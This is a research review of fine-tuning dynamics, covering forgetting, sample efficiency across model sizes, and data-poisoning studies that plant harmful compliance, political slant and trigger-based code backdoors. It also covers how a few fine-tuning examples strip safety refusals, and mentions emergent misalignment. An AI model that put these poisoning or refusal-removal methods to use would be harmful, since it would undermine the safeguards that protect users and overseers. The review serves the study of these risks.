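Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether more pretraining has to have this effect. Some of them had also worked on the original overtraining paper. For small weight changes, they approximate the damage as

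$$\text{rise in pretraining loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is how far fine-tuning moves the weights and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the error surface in that direction. Halving the curvature halves the damage, and halving the distance cuts it to a quarter. They pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens with a method that favors flatter regions. After fine-tuning on computer code, its pretraining loss rose by only 0.1, while that of an ordinary model that had learned the code equally well rose by 0.5. In a one-billion-parameter model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, a short final stage with this method reduced forgetting after math fine-tuning by 31%. Longer pretraining therefore makes a model fragile under the usual recipes, but other recipes can prevent much of the harm.

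### Length and size may have opposite effects

None of the overtraining results shows that larger models are harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The one-billion-parameter model began to decline at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, the 7-billion-parameter model would begin to decline at about 17.5 trillion tokens, and a larger model would be less fragile than a smaller one pretrained on the same amount of text. The paper does not test this, and developers often train larger models on more text. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter.

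The two papers behind the third view also seem to conflict. According to Ji and colleagues, more pretraining makes a model hold on to its pretrained behavior more strongly, but according to the overtraining paper, more pretraining makes it easier for fine-tuning to damage what the model learned in pretraining.

Both findings could occur because longer-trained models are more sensitive to further training. The same training would change such a model more, so it would lose more of its pretrained abilities during fine-tuning and then lose its fine-tuned behavior sooner during the next round. Rofin and colleagues similarly describe overtrained models as more prone to learn new features and to forget old ones. If this sensitivity is the cause, TinyLlama's faster rebound after more pretraining would not require a special pull towards the pretrained distribution.

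### Predictions that set this view apart

Two predictions follow from the third view but not from the others. First, a trained behavior should fade during unrelated training, and fade faster in larger models. Second, at a fixed size, more pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse even if the extra text is relevant to the new behavior. If fine-tuning only brought out what pretraining taught, more relevant text should help or at least do no harm. The OLMo-1B results support the second prediction. The first remains largely untested, because Ji and colleagues compared model sizes only when the later training taught the opposite behavior, while Huang and colleagues used unrelated training but did not isolate the effect of size.

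The waste office could test the first prediction with a small and a large model from the same family. It would train both until they recommended repair in 80% of new conversations, then train them on the rules for bulky waste and count how many examples each needed before that figure fell to 50%. It should also compare each model's new answers with those it gave before the repair training, which they should come to resemble if elasticity is the cause. If the models are merely fragile, the answers could change in any direction.

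## Do larger models need fewer examples?

Most of the evidence on the three views concerns trainable parameters, bits or how fast a score changes. But people who write training examples, or who worry that someone will slip a few into a dataset, care about the number of examples. Several studies find that larger models learn more from the same examples, but the results differ widely. In one translation experiment, doubling a model's size cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about 11. In a poisoning experiment, two models that differ in size by a factor of 22 need about the same number of examples.

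### A bound that shrinks with intrinsic dimension

The theoretical case starts from $d_{90}$, the smallest number of adjustable values that gets a model to 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance. Aghajanyan and colleagues, who found that $d_{90}$ tends to fall as models grow, connected it to examples with an argument about compression. If $d$ numbers specify everything that fine-tuning changed, training could have produced only a limited range of models. It is then unlikely that one of them fits the training examples by luck and fails on new ones. With high probability, the error on new inputs exceeds the error on the training examples by at most roughly

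$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples.

RoBERTa-Large needed 207 adjustable values for MRPC, which has 3,700 sentence pairs, so the bound is √(207/3,700) ≈ 0.24, or 24 percentage points. BERT-Base needed 1,608, which gives a bound of 66 points. BERT-Base would need 7.8 times as many pairs, or about 28,700, to reach the same 24-point bound, because the number of pairs needed for a given bound is proportional to $d$, the number of adjustable values.

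But this is only an upper bound on the gap between training error and error on new examples. The model with the smaller upper bound could still have the larger gap, or the gap might be two points for both models.

The bound is also very loose. A program that always answers "same meaning" may be wrong on only 33% of the MRPC pairs. An allowance of 66 points therefore can't guarantee that a model does better than this program, and an allowance of 24 points guarantees it only if the training error is below 9%. Even 24 points is an underestimate, because the formula leaves out a constant factor. The version that Zhu and colleagues proved for RL includes the constants, and it gives an allowance of 79 points for 207 numbers of 32 bits each.

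The values 207 and 1,608 come from models with different pretraining. Going from Base to Large within one family lowers $d$ by a factor of only 1.6 for BERT and 4.3 for RoBERTa. Like the bound for RL, this bound doesn't cover how many examples training needs to find a solution.

### Better pretraining leaves less to learn

Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, address the number of examples more directly. They picture a pretrained model as two parts, one that extracts features from an input and one that turns features into an answer. Fine-tuning inserts a small adapter between them to make the two fit a new task, which they call caulking. In the simplest case, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the error after $n$ examples is at most

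$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$$

where $\beta$ is higher when the adapter has a simpler job. With $\beta = 1$, it takes 1,000 examples to bring this quantity down to 0.01. With $\beta = 2$, it takes about 320.

In this theorem, better pretraining can change how fast the error falls with each extra fine-tuning example, because it raises $\beta$. Earlier theorems of this kind had separate terms for pretraining and fine-tuning data, so better pretraining could not affect that rate.

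Despite the title, "scale" in the theorem means the amount of pretraining data, not the number of parameters. The theorem also assumes that more pretraining leaves the adapter a simpler task, and Fukuchi and colleagues leave open which training method would guarantee this. Their experiments do compare model sizes. On clip-art images, an image classifier with 68 million parameters did well with a one-layer adapter, while one with 26 million needed a deeper adapter. This supports the idea that a larger model leaves the adapter a simpler task, but the experiments varied the adapter's depth, not the number of images.

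### Rare examples survive better in larger models

A different mechanism matters when the useful examples are scattered among many others. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) analyze a simple network that learns several tasks at once. Each task consists of features, and a feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. They prove that a network with room for $N$ features does best by keeping the $N$ features with the highest utility.

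Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that in each task the first feature contributes 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns nothing from the rare task, however much data it is trained on, while a network with room for five learns the rare task's first feature.

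The small network responds to each rare example, but the common examples that follow overwrite the change, so its learning doesn't accumulate. A large network has already learned the common tasks well, so they no longer change its weights much, and it retains what it learns from one rare example until the next.

To see whether this happens in language models, Huang and colleagues pretrained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks, such as comparing two tokens according to a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. In one test, the researchers added 100 examples of the comparison task every 100 batches. They measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction the task required, where 0 means no interference. The average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model and less than 0.0001 in the billion-parameter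 model.

Huang and colleagues stress that their claim goes beyond sample efficiency, since the small model in their account would fail even with unlimited data. Their account also concerns pretraining, but if the same mechanism operates in fine-tuning, size should help most when a few relevant examples are mixed into a large dataset, as in a poisoning attack. It should help much less when every example teaches the wanted behavior, as in the waste office's several hundred conversations about repairs.

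### A scaling law for fine-tuning

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that larger models are more sample-efficient. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez et al., 2021) studied fine-tuning by comparing fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, varied both model size and the number of fine-tuning examples. They pretrained models of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters on the same text, which removes a common confound, and fine-tuned them to translate or to summarize news. The prediction error $L$ on test data followed

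$$L = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $X$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $E$ is the error that would remain even with unlimited size and data. The researchers fitted $A$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ separately for each task and method. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in the caulking theorem.) Solving for the number of examples that gives a fixed error,

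$$D = \left(\frac{A}{X^{\alpha}(L-E)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

so $D$ is proportional to $X^{-\alpha/\beta}$. For full fine-tuning on English-to-German translation, $\alpha$ is 0.52 and $\beta$ is 0.15, which makes the exponent −3.47. Doubling the model's size therefore divides the number of examples by $2^{3.47}$, or about 11. If a 1-billion-parameter model needs a million sentence pairs, a 2-billion-parameter model should need about 90,000.

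The same calculation gives very different answers for the other tasks and for LoRA:

| Task and method | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Fewer examples per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, full fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11 times |
| English to German, LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 22 times |
| English to Chinese, full fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5 times |
| English to Chinese, LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | 5,400 times |
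| Summarizing news, full fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.087 | 7 times |
| Summarizing news, LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 13 times |

The figure of 5,400 is so high because extra examples hardly improved the Chinese translations under LoRA, so it would take a huge number of them to make up for even a slightly worse starting model. A large saving can mean that larger models learn quickly, or that models of any size learn little from the data.

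Even the smaller predicted reductions can't be extrapolated far. In the German experiments with full fine-tuning, the datasets ran from 100,000 to 4.5 million pairs. By the formula, a model three times as large would need only 100,000 pairs to match the smaller model trained on 4.5 million. Doubling the model's size once or twice more takes the predicted requirement well below any dataset that Zhang and colleagues used for this method, and at 16 billion parameters the formula predicts that 67 sentence pairs could replace a million.

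The law also doesn't clearly show that larger models learn faster. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the reducible error, $L - E$, by $2^{-0.15}$, a cut of about 10% for every model size, because the formula has only one $\beta$. Doubling the model size cuts the reducible error by 30%. So the larger model needs fewer examples to reach a given error because its whole curve is lower, not because it improves more with each doubling of the data. These models had read both languages in pretraining, and the larger ones presumably translated better before they saw any sentence pairs. The formula can't show this, since it makes the error infinite when there are no examples.

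The researchers also tried a formula that adds separate terms for size and data. On average it predicted held-out results slightly less well, though it did marginally better for summarization and model size. They tuned the learning rate on the 1-billion-parameter model and used the same rate for all the others, so some of the larger models may have done worse than they could have.

One comparison does suggest that size itself has an effect. In the same German task, the exponent for the amount of pretraining text was 0.21, against 0.52 for parameters. Doubling the pretraining text would cut the number of examples needed by a factor of 2.6, while doubling the model's size would cut it by a factor of 11. However, the researchers used unfinished checkpoints of one model to stand in for shorter pretraining, which they admit is not ideal. A larger model may also retain more from the same text,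 which would fit the view that fine-tuning brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

### Twenty-four models and a few poisoned examples

Poisoning studies show more directly how models learn from small numbers of examples. A poisoned example is one that someone inserts, often among many ordinary ones, to teach an unwanted behavior. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the datasets described earlier, in which 25 to 100 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. They tested three behaviors: helping with harmful requests, showing a negative slant against a politician, and writing insecure code only when the prompt gave a particular year. The third is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input.

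They scored each model before and after training and took the difference as what it had learned. Then they estimated how this difference changed with the logarithm of model size, after allowing for the model's family and the share of poisoned examples. These are the results after five passes over the data:

| Behavior | Score range | Slope | p-value | Effect of a tenfold larger model, as a share of the range |
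|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 14.5% or 6.3% |
| Political slant | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 4.6% or 2.0% |
| Code backdoor | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.129 | 2.8% or 1.2% |

The last column has two figures because the paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm. A tenfold increase in size adds 2.3 to a natural logarithm, the usual default in statistical software, and 1 to a base-10 logarithm. A model ten times as large would therefore score 0.145 or 0.063 higher on harmful requests, respectively. Across the whole 48-fold range of sizes, the difference would be 0.24 or 0.11. The first two slopes are statistically significant, but the trend is gentle even by the larger figures.

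Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger models learning less. After a correction for singling out this family because it looked unusual, the estimated slope was −0.063 for harmful requests (96% probability that the trend is really reversed), −0.141 for political slant (over 99.9%) and −0.011 for the backdoor (64%). When Gemma 2 was excluded, the slopes for the other families were significant for all three behaviors after five passes. Bowen and colleagues point out that the smallest Gemma 2 model learned unusually much for its size, so the reversal may be due to that model rather than the larger ones.

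The trend is harder to interpret because the scores reward the quality of an answer as well as the change in behavior. An answer to a harmful request gets a high score only if it is willing, specific and convincing, and the other two scores also reward quality. A large model and a small one might abandon their old behavior after the same number of examples, and the large one would still score higher because it writes better answers. Bowen and colleagues chose such scores deliberately, which makes sense for estimating danger because a model must be both willing and able to do harm. But the scores don't separate how fast a model learns from how well it writes.

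The slopes also measure how much a model learned from a given number of examples, not how many it needed. An exploratory analysis partly addresses this by testing whether size mattered more when there were fewer poisoned examples. After five passes, it did for political slant (p = 0.024), but not clearly for the other two behaviors. If larger models' advantage grew as examples became scarcer, that would be good evidence that they need fewer, but a result for one behavior out of three is weak evidence.

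### When 250 documents are enough at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to teach a model a backdoor, in this case producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They trained 72 models in total, with three random seeds for each setup.

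At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach the backdoor, but 100 were not. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models also trained on far more ordinary text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the largest model learned the backdoor from a share more than 20 times smaller.

Souly and colleagues say this fits with the finding that larger models are easier to poison. If ordinary text dilutes the poison even slightly, something about the larger models must make up for it. But their other results suggest that dilution hardly matters, because the attack worked about as well when they trained the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text. If the amount of ordinary text makes no difference at a fixed size, and the number of poisoned documents needed is the same at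 every size, then size makes little difference.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, though. Suppose the smallest model needed 240 documents and the largest 110. Both would fail with 100 and succeed with 250, as they did in the experiment. So the result is compatible with a 22-fold increase in size reducing the number of documents needed by a factor of up to about 2.5.

Their fine-tuning experiments don't show whether model size matters, because they used only one open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the researchers varied the amount of ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether a backdoor took hold. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result. For anyone checking a dataset, the percentage of poisoned examples is therefore a poor guide to the risk.

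When the researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, it needed more poisoned examples if many of them fell in the same batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on the new behavior, and packing the examples together gives it fewer. The number of examples needed can therefore change with the batch size even when the model stays the same.

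Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, found that as more of the pretraining text was randomly corrupted, the effect on the model's predictions grew faster in larger models. But this effect measures general damage rather than how readily a model learns a particular behavior.

### One behavior spreads more in large models, another less

Larger models can need fewer examples or more, depending on what the examples teach. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5 models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one experiment, 100 poisoned examples taught the models to treat any text containing a chosen phrase as positive. The researchers then tested the models on negative texts with the phrase, from 13 datasets not used in training. The 3-billion-parameter model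 mislabeled more than twice as many texts as the smallest model. Both larger models came close to mislabeling all of them, so the test could hardly have shown a difference between those two. The larger models also needed fewer passes over the data to reach the same rate of mislabeling.

In a second experiment, the poisoned examples taught the models to give useless answers to any task that mentioned the phrase. This time the smallest model's average score fell by 36.9 points and the largest model's by only 25.0, even though the largest model's score presumably had further to fall, since larger models usually start with higher scores.

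Wan and colleagues attribute the first result to larger models being better at transferring what they learn from one task to another. But that ability should also have helped the useless answers spread. Another possibility is that the first behavior only attaches a new phrase to a distinction the models already know well, between praise and criticism, while the second conflicts with what they have learned about following instructions. That would fit the view that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing knowledge. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the experiments covered three model sizes from one family and used a single learning rate.

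### Varying size and data separately

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, come closest to the comparison needed to answer this question. They trained 14 models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The full dataset contains 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. They varied model size, LoRA rank and the amount of data one at a time. The data subsets were one-sixteenth, one-eighth, one-quarter and one-half of the full dataset, and each included all 160 experiments.

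Model size mattered little for people whose data the models hadn't seen. Within the Qwen3 family, the prediction error after fine-tuning was 0.528 nats for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.509 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The last two doublings of fine-tuning data lowered the larger model's error by 0.009 and 0.008 nats, so its error with only a quarter of the data was about 0.526, slightly better than the small model's with all of it. A 23-fold increase in size therefore reduced the data needed to match the small model's error by a factor of a little over four.

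Much of this advantage existed before fine-tuning, when the small model's error was 0.731 nats and the large model's was 0.647. Fine-tuning reduced the small model's error by more, 0.203 nats against 0.138, which narrowed the gap from 0.084 to 0.019. A higher LoRA rank could also make up for smaller size. The smallest Qwen model with a rank of 64 did slightly better than the largest with a rank of 4. A study that used only low ranks would have found a larger benefit from size.

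On kinds of experiments that were missing from the training data, a tenfold larger Qwen model predicted people's choices 0.118 nats better before fine-tuning and 0.104 nats better afterwards. On familiar kinds, its advantage shrank from 0.062 nats to 0.014. Fine-tuning closed most of the gap only where the new questions resembled the training data. For the waste office, this suggests that extra conversations about cracked screens could make a small model as good as a large one on cracked screens, but not on drafting a company's phone budget. An objective has to carry over to unfamiliar tasks like the budget, so counting the examples needed to do well on familiar questions could make small models look better than they are.

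### The saving follows the head start

We can compare three of these results by converting each to the factor by which the number of examples needed falls when the model doubles in size. This assumes that, within each result, the factor is the same for every doubling.

| Behavior | What the models knew beforehand | Fewer examples per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, full fine-tuning | Both languages, from pretraining | 5 to 11 times |
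| Predicting people's choices in familiar experiments | Enough to predict them moderately well | About 1.4 times |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Nothing, since training started from scratch | At most about 1.2 times |

Larger size reduced the number of examples needed most where pretraining had prepared the models best, and least where it had not prepared them at all. We would expect this if larger models need fewer examples mainly because they already know more. But this is only a pattern across three experiments that used different kinds of data and different measures of success. The last figure would also be too low if ordinary text dilutes the effect of poisoned documents, because the larger models were trained on more ordinary text.

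The remaining results can't be converted into example counts because Bowen and colleagues and Wan and colleagues mostly fixed the number of examples and compared scores. A larger model can score higher because it learned faster, started closer to the behavior or performs it more skillfully. Fixing the score and counting examples, as the translation formula does, removes the difference in skill, but a larger model can still need fewer examples because it started closer to the behavior. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more pretraining text, which reflects how developers work but changes both model size and the amount of pretraining text.

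### The experiment these studies leave out

None of these studies tunes the learning rate for each model size and then measures the fewest fine-tuning examples that size needs. Researchers could do this using the waste office's repair advice as the test behavior. They would take five model sizes from one family with a shared training history and fine-tune each on 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 conversations. They would try five learning rates and three random seeds for every combination, then find the smallest dataset with which each size recommends repair in 80% of new conversations. This would take 600 runs, but most would be short.

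If every model size used the same learning rate, the experiment could show a false trend in either direction. The number of passes also needs to be chosen carefully, since ten conversations provide very few gradient steps unless the model trains on them many times.

The researchers would also have to record how often each model recommends repair before training. Suppose the small model does so 20% of the time and the large one 60%. An 80% target would then exaggerate how fast the large model learns, because it starts closer to that target. The researchers could also count the conversations each model needs to get halfway from its starting rate to 100%, which means reaching 60% for the small model and 80% for the large one.

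Testing a second behavior that pretraining gives no reason to expect, such as ending every answer about batteries with the same made-up word, would help separate the first two views. If larger models needed fewer examples for both behaviors, that would suggest that size itself is the reason. If they needed fewer only for repair advice, the reason would more likely be what they already know.

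## Is the removal of safety behavior a fair sample?

In Bowen and colleagues' poisoning experiments, model size made the most difference when the examples taught a model to help with harmful requests. This may be a special case, because a model can usually write such answers before safety training teaches it to refuse. Fine-tuning then only has to remove the refusals. The best-known evidence that a handful of examples can change a model also comes from removing refusals, so it is important to know whether other changes take as few examples.

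### Ten examples for twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started this line of research with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They tested the models on 330 other harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of answers rated 5.

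| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The fine-tuning run on GPT-3.5 Turbo used ten examples and cost less than $0.20, while safety training uses thousands or millions of examples. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so the table can't show an effect of size.

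Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened safety, though much less. Training on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 everyday instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar but smaller set, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%.

### Newer models and services

Newer open models are not clearly harder to change. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, tested four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters on 1,900 harmful questions. Fine-tuning on just thirteen harmful examples made every model except Gemma 2 much less safe. Gemma 2 resisted most of the fine-tuning methods they tried. It is also the family in which Bowen and colleagues' size trend was reversed, so something about its training may be unusual.

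Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models on ordinary data only. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This looks far worse than the 2023 result with all of Alpaca, but the training also did a lot of general damage. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, 100 examples left refusals intact in both models. With 5,000 examples, the unsafe share reached 44.8% in Llama but only 9.1% in Qwen.

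Exact percentages are hard to compare between studies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that even the random seed affected the measured safety.

Fine-tuning services have changed more than the models have. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on October 23, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. It closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists only GPT-4.1 models. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI models, checks both the training data and the finished model's outputs for harmful content, and decides whether the customer may deploy the model. Such checks sometimes reject harmless work. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine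 tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model trained on data-analysis plans had failed a safety check that the same dataset had passed before.

None of these measures applies to open models, which anyone can download and fine-tune.

### Why refusals are so easy to remove

One explanation is elasticity, the pull back towards pretraining. Bach and colleagues describe this pull as orders of magnitude stronger than that of safety training, which uses a much smaller dataset. This would explain why data unrelated to harm can weaken refusals. But if the small size of the safety dataset were the whole reason, other fine-tuned behavior should be equally fragile.

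Guo and colleagues tested this with two skills, answering science questions and answering questions about news articles. They trained each model on one skill, then on 100 ordinary examples.

| Skill and model | Original chat model | After training on the skill | After 100 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| Science, Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News, Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
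| News, Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

They conclude that refusals are unusually fragile, since these scores fell much less than safety did. However, the models already had most of these skills before the skill training. In three of the four rows, the final score is below the original one, so the 100 examples removed any gain from the skill training. Those rows mostly show that older knowledge survives better than refusals do, which is what elasticity predicts. Only Qwen's news score rose substantially from the skill training, by 7.3 points, and it then lost about a fifth of that gain. This row counts against elasticity as a full explanation, but it is a single result.

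A second explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions of base models with those of their safety-trained versions and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens. They also had base models, which have had no safety training, continue from the opening words of a refusal. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B.

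Qi and colleagues argue that safety training can take a shortcut by changing mainly the first few words of a response. Example refusals start from the first word, so the model gets no practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. Fine-tuning then has only a few predictions to change. When Qi and colleagues trained a chat model on harmful examples, those early predictions changed the most, and limiting that change made safety last longer.

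Guo and colleagues found that a refusal's opening words also reduce unsafe answers from models that have lost their refusals. In two versions of Llama with extra safety training, starting each answer with an apology cut the share of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. The second model often gave an unsafe answer even after apologizing, so the first words can't fully explain the loss of safety behavior.

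Safety training can be deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged method that made unsafe text less likely throughout the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its effect was 2.7 times as strong as the standard method's. If refusals are easy to remove because safety training is shallow, a model trained this way should lose them less easily.

The third explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the network. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that a single direction in a model's activations (the numbers each layer produces) controls whether the model refuses. Removing it made chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found a separate direction for each type of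 refusal, but changing any of them had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused.

*Refusal Steering* (2025) argues that refusal is more spread out, because the ten largest components of the direction it found in an 80-billion-parameter model made up only 1.9% of the total. This is weak evidence against a single refusal direction, because one direction can have thousands of components, just as northeast has a northern and an eastern component.

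Guo and colleagues trace the change to the network's last layers. After 100 ordinary examples, refusals had become 11.2 times as sensitive to small weight changes in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2 times for science answers. They also copied the final layer's activations from a safe model into one that had lost its refusals, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This second result is weak evidence of where the change happened, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would transfer nearly any difference between two models.

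These explanations are compatible. The model learns the content of harmful answers during pretraining, and a small part of the network may determine whether its response opens with a refusal.

### Restoring refusals

If fine-tuning disables refusals without erasing what they depend on, restoring them should also take few examples. *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate mechanisms, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples brought the share of unsafe responses back to 0% after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 ordinary ones. However, a model that refused every request would also score 0%, and multiple-choice tests of its other abilities might not detect that it was doing so.

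Refusals are harder to restore after training on harmful data. Zhang and colleagues trained two such models on safety datasets of 500 and 950 examples, with only partial success. Mixing safety examples into the harmful data also helps only partly. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the original 1.8%.

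Still, the quick recovery after ordinary training suggests that fragility isn't the only reason safety behavior is easy to remove. A few examples can make a model either stop or start refusing, as long as it already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

### What a removed restraint can tell us

The argument against generalizing from these results is that removing a restraint requires no new ability or aim. The training only has to change which of two available responses the model gives. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the researchers behind the 2023 study, concludes that their fine-tuning "does not add new undesirable behaviors to the model" but removes guardrails and reveals behaviors that were already there.

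The waste office's objective is different because no earlier training stage produced a model that tried to keep people's phones in use, so fine-tuning can't simply uncover that behavior. The model may know how to replace a cracked screen, but it also has to learn from the examples which outcome to pursue and what to do when a repair costs more than a new phone.

The case for generalizing from safety removal to new objectives is that both must change a model's behavior across many kinds of requests. Fine-tuning on ten examples changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers across 11 categories of requests that weren't in its training data, which memorizing ten answers could not explain. Fine-tuned behavior often spreads much less, as with the model that learned to box its math answers but rarely boxed any others.

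But ten examples may have had such a broad effect because of earlier training. Pretraining and safety training had already taught the model to treat very different harmful requests alike, and the shared control described by Joad and colleagues suggests how a few examples could affect them all at once. If so, ten examples were enough only because developers had already done far more safety training across all those categories. Removing refusals would then be a fair sample of changes that reverse a distinction the model already makes. It would be much weaker evidence of how many examples a model needs to learn an objective that requires a new distinction.

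Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model broadly harmful, is harder to explain as the loss of a restraint, because the harm goes beyond complying with harmful requests. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) produced it in models of three sizes, then at least partly reversed it in every case except the smallest model trained on code. The paper suggests that both the harm and the recovery could depend on model size.

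### The cost of putting a value in

Experiments on instilling a value have used far more data. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 invented documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A language model then graded both copies' answers to 26 questions about situations that affect animals. The copy trained on documents scored 77%, and the other scored 40%.

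However, the documents were much longer than the answers. The first model trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times as many as the second model's 0.19 million, so the difference may come from the amount of text rather than its form. The subject of the documents may also matter less than one might infer from the 77%. In a separate comparison, a model trained on animal-welfare documents scored 55.7% on the same test, and one trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8%.

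Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, and this survived later training on ordinary instructions. Their advantage on the animal test didn't last. After 2,500 examples unrelated to animals, the document-trained model led by 47.9% to 41.7%, and after 5,000 the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%. The gap closed partly because the other model's score rose during this unrelated training, so the test may partly measure how well a model answers questions in general.

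Tice and colleagues used roughly 7.5 million invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, totaling about 5.5 billion tokens, to make harmful choices rarer. That is about 2,800 documents for each test question in the main set. Harmful choices also fell from 40% to 6% in scenarios for which they had written no documents.

One-eleventh of the material achieved nearly the same result. In another version, they added 500 million tokens of these documents at the end of pretraining. After the same later fine-tuning, that model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on the documents throughout.

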